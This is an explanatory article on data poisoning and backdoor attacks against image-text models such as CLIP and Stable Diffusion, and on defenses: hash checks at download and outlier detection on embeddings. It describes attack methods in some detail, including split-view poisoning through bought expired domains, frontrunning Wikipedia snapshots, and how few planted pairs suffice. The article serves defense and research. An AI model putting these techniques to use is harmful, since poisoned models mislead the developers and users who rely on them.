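# Defending web-scale image-text training data and models against poisoning and backdoors

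## How a few planted image-caption pairs change a model

Image-text models are machine-learning systems that connect pictures with written language. Some match existing pictures to phrases, for search or classification, and others generate new pictures from written prompts. Developers train them on pairs, each made up of an image and the caption or descriptive text that appeared beside it on a web page. Automatic crawlers gather these pairs by the hundred million, and nobody looks through them before training starts. Anyone who posts a picture with a line of text may therefore end up supplying training data. Posting pairs in order to change what a model learns is called poisoning.

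Research on the problem concentrates on CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021 that matches pictures with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. Many developers build other systems on these models, so a fault in either can spread to those systems.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder converts a picture into a long list of numbers, and the text encoder converts a caption into another list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, is like an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike they are, and it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

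Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the internet. An ordinary supervised classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled with classes from a fixed list; ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 such classes and 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP has no list. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, which allow N × N combinations of a picture with a caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true combinations get high similarity and all the others get low similarity. The quantity that training reduces is the symmetric contrastive loss:

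$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders, and lowering it exaggerates the differences between similarities. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$ among the N images, which makes the loss symmetric.

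A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, makes this concrete:

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a ripe banana" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| photo of a banana | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| photo of a bicycle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Dividing the dog's row by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3, 1, 1, and the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7. The right caption's share is 20.1 out of 25.5, or 0.79, and the negative logarithm of 0.79 is 0.24. The banana's row also gives 0.24. The bicycle's row gives 0.41, because the bicycle photo is a little too close to the dog caption. The columns work the same way, and the average of all six terms is a loss of 0.30.

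Suppose somebody planted the middle pair. The caption is still "a ripe banana", but the picture is of a spaniel, so its row of similarities is 0.3, 0.1, 0.1. Only 0.11 of the probability falls on the caption that came with the picture. The row's contribution to the loss rises from 0.24 to 2.24, and the loss for the whole batch rises to 0.85. The loss doesn't depend on whether a caption is true, so training lowers it by moving the spaniel's embedding towards the banana caption and away from the dog caption. The pull on a pair's own similarity is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.89 for the planted pair and 0.21 for the genuine one, so the pull on the planted pair is about four times as strong.

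After training, CLIP can classify pictures without any further examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP predicts the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. The best model of Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on all the labelled images. Developers also use the image encoder alone and train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings.

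### How a text-to-image model learns

Text-to-image diffusion models also learn from image-caption pairs, by removing noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. A separate network first compresses each training image into a smaller array, the latent. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, at a randomly chosen strength $t$, and gives the noisy result $z_t$ to a network $\epsilon_\theta$ together with the encoded caption $c$. The network learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$, averaged over images and noise levels. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the final latent.

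The caption enters through cross-attention. Each position in the image produces a query vector, and each word of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer stacks these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each position therefore receives an average of the words' values, weighted by how well its query fits each word's key. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights in Imagen, a Google model, and found that the positions that made up a bear put their weight on the word "bear". They could also swap one word in a prompt and preserve the layout of the picture by keeping the old weights. So the links between words and image regions are in identifiable places in the network, and the training pairs set them. In this kind of model,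 the trigger of an attack is usually in the prompt, and the damage appears in the picture.

### Targeted poisoning, backdoors and their measures

One example can serve for all the attack types. An attacker wants a CLIP model to see bananas where there are none.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a single photograph, such as one of a particular spaniel, and plants training pairs that match it with captions about bananas. If the attack works, the model classifies that photograph as a banana but still classifies other spaniels correctly.

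A backdoor is a more general attack, in which the attacker tries to make the model label any picture a banana whenever she chooses. She plants pairs in which various pictures carry the same small checkerboard patch and have banana captions. The trained model still labels an ordinary photo of a bus correctly, but labels the same photo a banana if the patch is added. The patch, called the trigger, can be small (in the original experiments it covered less than 1% of the image). Other triggers are faint patterns or distortions that a person would miss.

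Both attacks leave a mismatch between picture and caption, which a filter can look for, for instance by discarding pairs with a low CLIP score. A clean-label poison avoids the mismatch by putting the trigger only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas, but this makes the attack less effective. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), a clean-label backdoor needed 0.07% of the training pairs to work 95% of the time in a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, while the ordinary patch worked every time with 0.01%. With a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, the clean-label backdoor worked only 19% of the time at the same 0.07%.

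These percentages are attack success rates (ASR). For a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to the ImageNet test pictures and counts how many the model labels as bananas. Targeted poisoning concerns a single picture, so the tester repeats the attack on many models and counts the successes. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that the model still gets right, and a competent attack barely changes it. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, it was between 16.2% and 17.1% for every poisoned ResNet-50, far below OpenAI's 76.2%, because they trained on only 2.3 million pairs. Much of the academic work on poisoning uses about this much data, which also lowers the accuracies it reports.

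### How little poison is enough

The figures usually quoted in this field come from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). Successful backdoors in supervised learning generally require poisoning 1% to 10% of the training data. For CLIP, 1% would be four million image-caption pairs, which few attackers could plant. Carlini and Terzis tested whether far fewer pairs could backdoor a model that learns from captions.

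"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" reports attacks on CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, another web collection. Each targeted poisoning attack planted pairs that matched a random picture with captions for a random ImageNet class. The attack success rate was measured over 32 models. Three planted pairs among 3 million (0.0001%) made the model assign the picture to the chosen class 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Fifteen pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, 300 pairs among 3 million (0.01%) gave a success rate of about 50%. None of the attacks significantly reduced the models' accuracy on clean images.

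The backdoor figure is probably low. Huang and colleagues reached 100% attack success at the same poisoning rate, also on Conceptual Captions. Their planted captions followed the template that the tester later uses for zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis assumed that a backdoor attacker would not know it. That may account for much of the gap. The result also depends on how the victim uses the model. Carlini and Terzis found models whose zero-shot classifier had the backdoor while a linear probe on the same encoder did not.

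An attack's strength may depend more on the number of planted pairs than on their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis planted 300 pairs and increased the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the attack stayed about as strong. With 75 planted pairs, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and then weakened. Fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gave a similar result for language models. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether there were a thousand clean examples or a hundred thousand.

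If a backdoor's success depends on the share of training pairs that are planted, poisoning 0.01% of a billion-pair corpus takes 100,000 pairs, but if it depends on their number, a few hundred might be enough. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test larger datasets, and the weakening at 75 pairs is a reason to doubt that the number alone matters. Still, a defender should not rely on a large dataset to dilute planted pairs. Larger models gave no protection either. An image-text model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

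### Why captions make the model so sensitive

The way CLIP builds its training batches partly explains why a few planted pairs can change the model. Radford and colleagues observe that each training step amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes (their batch size) and one example of each. In supervised training on ImageNet, a spaniel labeled "banana" competes with well over a thousand real bananas that train the same output. In a CLIP batch, the planted pair is the only example of its class, and any other banana caption counts as a wrong answer. This argument is informal, but it fits experiments on how quickly attacks succeed. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) reports that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack on CLIP, while supervised models need several. At a poison rate of 0.01%, planted pairs were already inseparable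 from clean ones after one pass through the whole dataset.

Memorization probably also helps a few planted pairs change a model. Carlini and Terzis point out that the gap between performance on training data and on new data is wider in contrastive models than in supervised ones. *Captured by Captions* (2025) finds that CLIP's level of memorization falls between those of supervised models and models trained on images alone. Only 47 of the 500 examples that CLIP memorized most were also among the top 500 for an image-only encoder, so captions seem to affect which examples are memorized.

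A supervised model can fit a wrong label only by changing how it treats the image. CLIP can instead leave the spaniel image's embedding where it is and move the embedding of the banana caption, and the attacker does not control which happens. Carlini and Terzis say this makes contrastive models harder to poison, though their attacks still work at low poisoning rates.

Contrastive training also undermines some older defenses. In supervised learning, a backdoor is an easy shortcut, so the loss on poisoned examples drops much faster than the loss on clean ones, and the poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal features. Many detectors look for one of these signs. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of training in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* and found neither sign in the contrastive models: poisoned and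 clean examples were learned at a similar pace, and the features of the poisoned images overlapped with those of the target class. They trained their encoders on images alone and poisoned 1% of the data, a hundred times the rate needed to backdoor CLIP. Their result is a good reason to distrust supervised detectors on CLIP, but weaker evidence that the features of poisoned images would overlap with the target class there too.

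### Two kinds of attacker

Defenses differ most in what they assume the attacker can do. One kind of attacker only plants data. *CBV* (2026), a paper on backdoors in vision-language models, assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training procedure and cannot influence the training. An attacker may also get pictures into someone else's dataset, for instance by buying expired domains that its links still point to. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more, including the model's structure and the training algorithm, and can plant up to 0.05% of the pairs for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for a backdoor, but still cannot interfere with the training itself. Artists who alter their own published pictures to spoil them for model training are technically in the same position, though they are defending their own work.

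The other kind of attacker trains the model herself. In this attack, which Huang and colleagues call training manipulation, she controls the data and the loss function, builds in the backdoor, and releases the checkpoint for others to download. She can use as much poison as she likes and add terms to the loss that make the backdoor harder to find or remove. The victim never sees the training set, so he can't filter the data or train more carefully, and has to judge the weights as they are. Someone who downloads a checkpoint that an honest laboratory trained on poisoned web data is in the same position, except that nobody has tried to hide the backdoor in the weights.

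### What a defender cannot do, and where she can act

Checking a billion pairs by hand, at one second each, would take almost 32 years nonstop. Carlini and Terzis note that it would also defeat the purpose of using web data, which is attractive because nobody has to review it. Manual review would also miss a clean-label pair with a faint trigger.

One might next try dropping a suspicious part of the data, retraining, and checking whether the problem has gone. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to train each model on 3 million pairs, and 600 on 15 million. OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 processors, or roughly 74,000 GPU-hours. Hardly anyone can repeat a training run that large, though a laboratory can repeat the small experiment dozens of times.

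The defender's worst handicap is lack of information. Huang and colleagues assume that she does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target class, or which pairs are poisoned. She cannot tell how much data to discard without knowing the poison rate. She also cannot compute the attack success rate (ASR), because only the attacker, or a researcher simulating one, knows which patch to test. She can measure clean accuracy, but the attack leaves it unchanged.

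There remain six points at which she can intervene.

| Point | What the defender has | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Download | a list of links with captions | check that each image is still the one that the list's compilers saw |
| Filtering | the pairs | drop those that look planted |
| Training | the pairs and the training procedure | change the procedure so that the model does not absorb planted pairs |
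| Repair | a finished model and a small trusted dataset | train further to erase the backdoor |
| Scanning | a checkpoint of uncertain origin | search it for a hidden trigger before using it |
| Run time | a model in service and its incoming inputs | stop inputs that seem to carry a trigger |

A company that trains its own model can act at all of these points. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can only repair it, scan it or use run-time checks. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger that a model scan or input check could find, so defenses against it focus mainly on the data, training and repair.

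## Checking downloaded images against stored fingerprints

Defenders can first stop a planted image-text pair when the images are downloaded. Large public image-text datasets are usually tables without the images themselves. Each row holds an image's web address, the caption that appeared there and a few details such as the image's size, so anyone training on the dataset must download the images from the original websites. The best-known of these tables is LAION-5B, which has more than five billion links and was compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the companies behind Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of it. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and other people own the copyright. In *Questions, answered*, LAION tells owners who want an image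 deleted that it stores no images and so has nothing to delete.

### How a list of links goes bad

The curator of an image-text dataset sees each picture once, when compiling the list of links and captions. A trainer who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever the websites serve by then. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used the name "split-view poisoning" for the attack that exploits this difference. Expired domain names make it cheap. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can register it, receive every request for the old pictures and answer with different ones. The attacker doesn't need to know when a trainer will download the dataset, but can't change the captions, because they are in the curator's list.

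To find out how many links were exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then checked which expired names a registrar offered for sale, and worked out what share of each dataset an attacker could buy for $1,000, starting with the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

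| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
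| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older lists have mostly decayed further, so the newer ones in the table are probably worse now than in 2022. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

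Carlini and colleagues estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M (roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images, respectively) costs $60. That covers one year's registration of the domains at Google Domains' July 2023 prices. Huang and colleagues cite the study for a cost of $10 to poison the same share of a web-scale dataset, while the workshop slides for *CleanCLIP* by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) give $60. Carlini and colleagues extend their figure to every dataset they examined, but elsewhere they write only that poisoning "often" costs that little, and the last column of the table suggests that the largest lists may cost more.

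An attacker can poison a model by controlling only the pictures, not the captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated targeted poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they took 1,000 pairs whose captions already mentioned the class and replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one. The trained CLIP model assigned six of the ten planted pictures to the attack's intended wrong class. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, from domains that together cost at most $1,000. The same method made Stable Diffusion's safety filter reject harmless pictures in about 90% of attempts. Ten targets of each kind in one model is a small sample, but $1,000 would buy control of about 200,000 images in LAION-400M, far more than the 1,000 each attack used.

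The attack also needs people who still download the images on the list. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged who made the requests. After excluding search engines and other crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator in expired domains who served advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

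### Comparing hashes

The remedy uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to construct a second file that matches a given string. The string therefore serves as the file's fingerprint. The check has three steps:

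1. When the curator collects image $x_i$ from its address, she computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ and adds it to the row with the link and the caption.
2. The trainer later fetches whatever is at that address, $x_i'$, and computes $H(x_i')$ with the same function.
3. If $H(x_i') = h_i$, he keeps the pair. Otherwise he drops it.

Suppose the buyer of an expired domain replaces a photo of a banana with the spaniel from the earlier example. The spaniel's hash differs from the stored one, so the pair never reaches training. The hashes are small enough to publish easily. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 5.5 billion links take up 176 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images would need.

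Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack reveals no fundamental flaw because a standard integrity check stops it. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly every large dataset of the past decade lacked the check. They compared their attack to SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases that remains worrying because programmers do not always apply the known fix. Their reply makes a persuasive case that the attack is dangerous, but it raises the question of why curators and trainers had left out a check that takes so little effort.

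### What the check throws away

Websites often change their images for innocent reasons, such as recompressing them, cropping them, or replacing them with larger versions, and any of these changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The strict check would therefore drop 1.8 million images that a trainer could still download, almost none of which looked suspicious in the search for past attacks.

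Images in newer datasets also change. Five months after the release of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million of its 408 million images had been modified. They did not have the original files, so they counted an image as modified if the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and the original embedding was below 0.99. A trainer who requires exact hash matches loses a large part of the dataset, and loses more each year.

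A perceptual hash avoids most of this loss because it summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes such hashes. They would catch a replacement that wasn't designed to evade them, such as a speculator's advertisement. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the picture it replaces, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

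A trainer could also use a failed hash check as a reason to inspect an image more closely. An image that still matches its hash cannot have been planted by someone who later bought the domain, so the trainer could run slower checks only on images that don't match, or drop a changed image only if its domain has also changed owners. The ownership rule would keep most of the harmlessly changed images, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

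### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

Only the two oldest datasets in the table, PubFig and FaceScrub, had cryptographic hashes before the study. The hashes gave little protection because most of the scripts people used to download these datasets ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three other large web datasets came out without hashes after the paper's first version was public.

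DataComp CommonPool, the largest of the newer image-text lists, does include fingerprints. Released in April 2023 with 12.8 billion pairs, it is also a table of links, and *DataComp* (2023) gives the purpose of its SHA-256 column as "Safeguard for data poisoning". Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets by 2025, and every CommonPool user still has to scrape the images from the web.

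LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. According to LAION (2024), the new version contains 5.5 billion links, with image hashes that LAION computed in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues. It is still being downloaded. In May 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for one English subset showed 1,781 downloads in the previous month.

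Two details weaken this protection. First, LAION gathered its links from web crawls that ended in September 2022, months before it computed the hashes. If it computed them from fresh downloads, any replacement image that somebody had put up in the meantime has a valid hash. Second, LAION names MD5 and SHA-1, while Carlini and colleagues write of SHA-256. Researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. This doesn't help the buyer of an expired domain, who would have to match the hash of an image somebody else made. It could help an attacker who supplied the original image, so SHA-256 is safer.

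Published hashes have no effect unless the download tool checks images against them. Most trainers use img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests logged by Carlini and colleagues, who also added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 hashes. According to its manual on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns verification on. The manual recommends this to users who "want to be extra safe" and adds that some of the rejected images are still good. Carlini and colleagues say LAION made its hashes optional for the same reason, since many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. A trainer who uses the default settings therefore has no protection against split-view poisoning, even if his dataset includes hashes.

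### Snapshots at predictable times

Hashes do nothing against a second attack, in which the content is already poisoned when the curator records it. Wikipedia is the main example. It doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, but it regularly publishes complete copies of its articles. Many language datasets come from these copies, and several image-text lists include pictures from Wikipedia articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently.

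Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day and follows a fixed, public order, so an attacker can estimate when an article will be copied and edit it just before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of public edit history that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Real attackers would poison fewer articles, since Wikipedia bans accounts and limits how fast they can edit.

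Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which force the attacker to keep an edit in place for longer. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when an article will be copied. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit is still there when its article is copied in only about 2.5/24 of cases, which protects roughly 90% of the articles. Wikipedia could also hold the finished copy for a day before release and apply the corrections trusted moderators make during that day. Moderators undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay leaves a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. Both remedies work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators, and neither stops an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

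### Official guidance

In May 2025, *AI Data Security*, published by the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, announced the agency's joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance names both split-view and frontrunning poisoning and estimates that a suitable domain can cost as little as tens of dollars. The magazine writes that attackers "have been seen using" these methods, but Carlini and colleagues had looked for real cases of split-view poisoning and found none.

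The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the recommended measures for outside data: provenance checks, digital signatures, screening for malicious material, and a requirement that vendors verify the integrity of what they supply. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. Signing a dataset's table would also protect the hashes published in it, which are useless if an attacker can rewrite them. The guidance is not binding, and it may not reach the people who compile these tables. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes the guidance's main audience as government agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure.

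### What a matching hash proves

The method depends on an honest curator and a clean first copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every link, caption and hash, similar to the logs browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, so that a curator whose systems were compromised could not send different tables to different people without being noticed. They see no simple fix for raw web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with. A trainer could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them, but they leave the details to future work.

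A matching hash proves that a picture is the one the curator recorded, but is no evidence that the picture was harmless. LAION had computed hashes for LAION-5B months before researchers at Stanford reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to suspected abuse material, and any of those pictures that had not changed since hashing would have passed the check. LAION later compared the same hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images, which let it find and remove 2,236 links without opening them. This worked because somebody had already identified the images, and nobody has such a list for poisoned images. If an attacker posts a picture and caption before the crawl, the curator records a correct hash for the planted picture, which will then pass every later check as long as it stays unchanged.

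## Finding poisoned images as outliers in Conceptual Captions

After downloading the dataset, the trainer has another chance to catch poisoned images and drop suspicious pairs. Detectors from supervised learning are of limited use here, partly because many need class labels, which web captions do not provide. Huang and colleagues instead applied outlier detection to Conceptual Captions, using an old branch of data mining that looks for points unusually far from the rest.

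### Training on the suspect data first

The defender first trains an ordinary CLIP model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned images. To score an image, the detector draws a random batch of pairs, uses this model to embed their images and captions, and measures how far the image's embedding is from the nearest ones. After scoring every image, the defender removes those with the highest scores, discards the first model and trains a second one on the remaining data.

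The first model has to be trained on the poisoned data because a checkerboard patch has little effect on an encoder that never learned to associate it with anything. After training on the poisoned pairs, the encoder responds strongly to the patch. It places photographs of buses, dogs and kitchens that contain the patch in one region of the embedding space, away from clean photographs of the same things.

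Comparing each image with all the others would be very slow in a dataset of millions, so Huang and colleagues used random batches of 2,048 pairs and looked at each image's 16 nearest neighbours.

### Three scores for a sparse neighbourhood

The simplest score is the k-distance, $k\text{-dist}(q)$, which is the distance from an image embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. A large value means that few other points are nearby. Images of some ordinary subjects are also far apart in the embedding space, so they can score high too.

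The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, corrects for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A score near 1 means that the area around the image is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, and a higher score means that the image is more isolated than they are.

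An invented example with nine images on a line and $k = 2$ shows the difference. Four dog photos lie close together, four landscapes lie far apart, and one poisoned image lies by itself near the dogs.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 1 | 0 | dogs 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dog 2 | 1 | dogs 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| dog 3 | 2 | dogs 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
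| dog 4 | 3 | dogs 3 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| poisoned image | 8 | dogs 4 and 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| landscape 1 | 30 | landscapes 2 and 3 | 12 | 2 |
| landscape 2 | 36 | landscapes 1 and 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| landscape 3 | 42 | landscapes 2 and 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| landscape 4 | 48 | landscapes 3 and 2 | 12 | 2 |

The poisoned image's second-nearest neighbour is dog 3, at a distance of 6. Its two neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (6/2 + 6/1)/2 = 4.5. By k-distance alone, two landscapes rank above the poisoned image and two others tie with it. SLOF ranks the poisoned image first, and no clean image scores above 2.

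Dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO, adds a further correction. On a line, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, but on a flat sheet it grows with $r^2$, so a given difference in distance says more about density on the sheet. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this growth. If $F(r)$ is the probability that another point falls within distance $r$, LID is the value that $r F'(r)/F(r)$ approaches as $r$ shrinks to zero. For $F(r) = cr^2$ it is 2. DAO estimates the LID around each neighbour and uses it as an exponent:

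$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}$$

DAO is the same as SLOF when the exponent is 1 everywhere. With an exponent of 2, the poisoned image in the example would score (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5, and the highest-scoring clean image would score 4. Huang and colleagues consider DAO better founded than SLOF, though the two scores rarely differ much in their experiments.

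### Why rare poisons stand apart

At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains about 0.1 poisoned images on average. If a batch contains one, the chance that the other 1,023 images are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. The poisoned image then has only clean neighbours, which are far away, whereas an ordinary picture of a dog usually has closer neighbours because its batch includes other animals.

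This argument implies that the method should break down once poisoned images become common enough to be one another's neighbours. Huang and colleagues tested it with the patch trigger and a ResNet-50 image encoder. The middle column below is calculated by multiplication, and the last three columns give the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores above a random clean one.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images per batch of 2,048 | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
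|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% | 99.66% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

SLOF and DAO collapse at 10%, presumably because they compare poisoned images with other poisoned images whose surroundings are just as sparse. Using 256 neighbours instead of 16 reaches past the 205 poisoned images and restores detection. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because detection is nearly perfect at 1% and 5%, where a poisoned image already has more than 16 poisoned companions in an average batch. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned region as less dense than clean regions, which would help explain the k-distance figures but not those of SLOF, a score that discounts sparseness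 shared by the neighbours.

High poisoning rates matter little in practice for web data, because Huang and colleagues estimate that poisoning 0.1% of a web-scale dataset costs $10,000, a thousand times their estimate for 0.01%.

### Detection by trigger

Huang and colleagues ran ten attacks against each of two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16). Seven of the attacks used the patch, its clean-label version, a photo filter (Nashville), a slight distortion (WaNet), a faint overlay of Hello Kitty (Blend), a repeating pattern (SIG) and a pattern from an image generator (BLTO). Two more mixed three triggers, which pointed to one class in one attack and to several in the other. The tenth was targeted poisoning.

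| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR | ResNet-50: DAO | ViT-B/16: ASR | ViT-B/16: DAO | ViT-B/16: k-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 95.27% | 98.48% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 97.06% | 19.0% | 70.82% | 69.22% |
| Nashville | 78.7% | 99.62% | 41.4% | 96.83% | 99.06% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 99.85% | 12.2% | 95.59% | 98.45% |
| Blend | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 84.50% | 99.68% |
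| SIG | 67.3% | 99.69% | 82.9% | 96.06% | 99.33% |
| BLTO | 98.3% | 99.86% | 13.2% | 94.34% | 91.24% |
| Three triggers, one class | 79.5% | 99.67% | 28.5% | 96.61% | 95.50% |
| Three triggers, several classes | 74.7% | 98.76% | 36.2% | 86.81% | 78.28% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 98.16% | 95.71% |

The figures under DAO and k-distance are again AUCs. The poison rate was 0.01% for targeted poisoning and for the patch on ResNet-50, 0.07% for the clean-label patch, and 0.1% for everything else.

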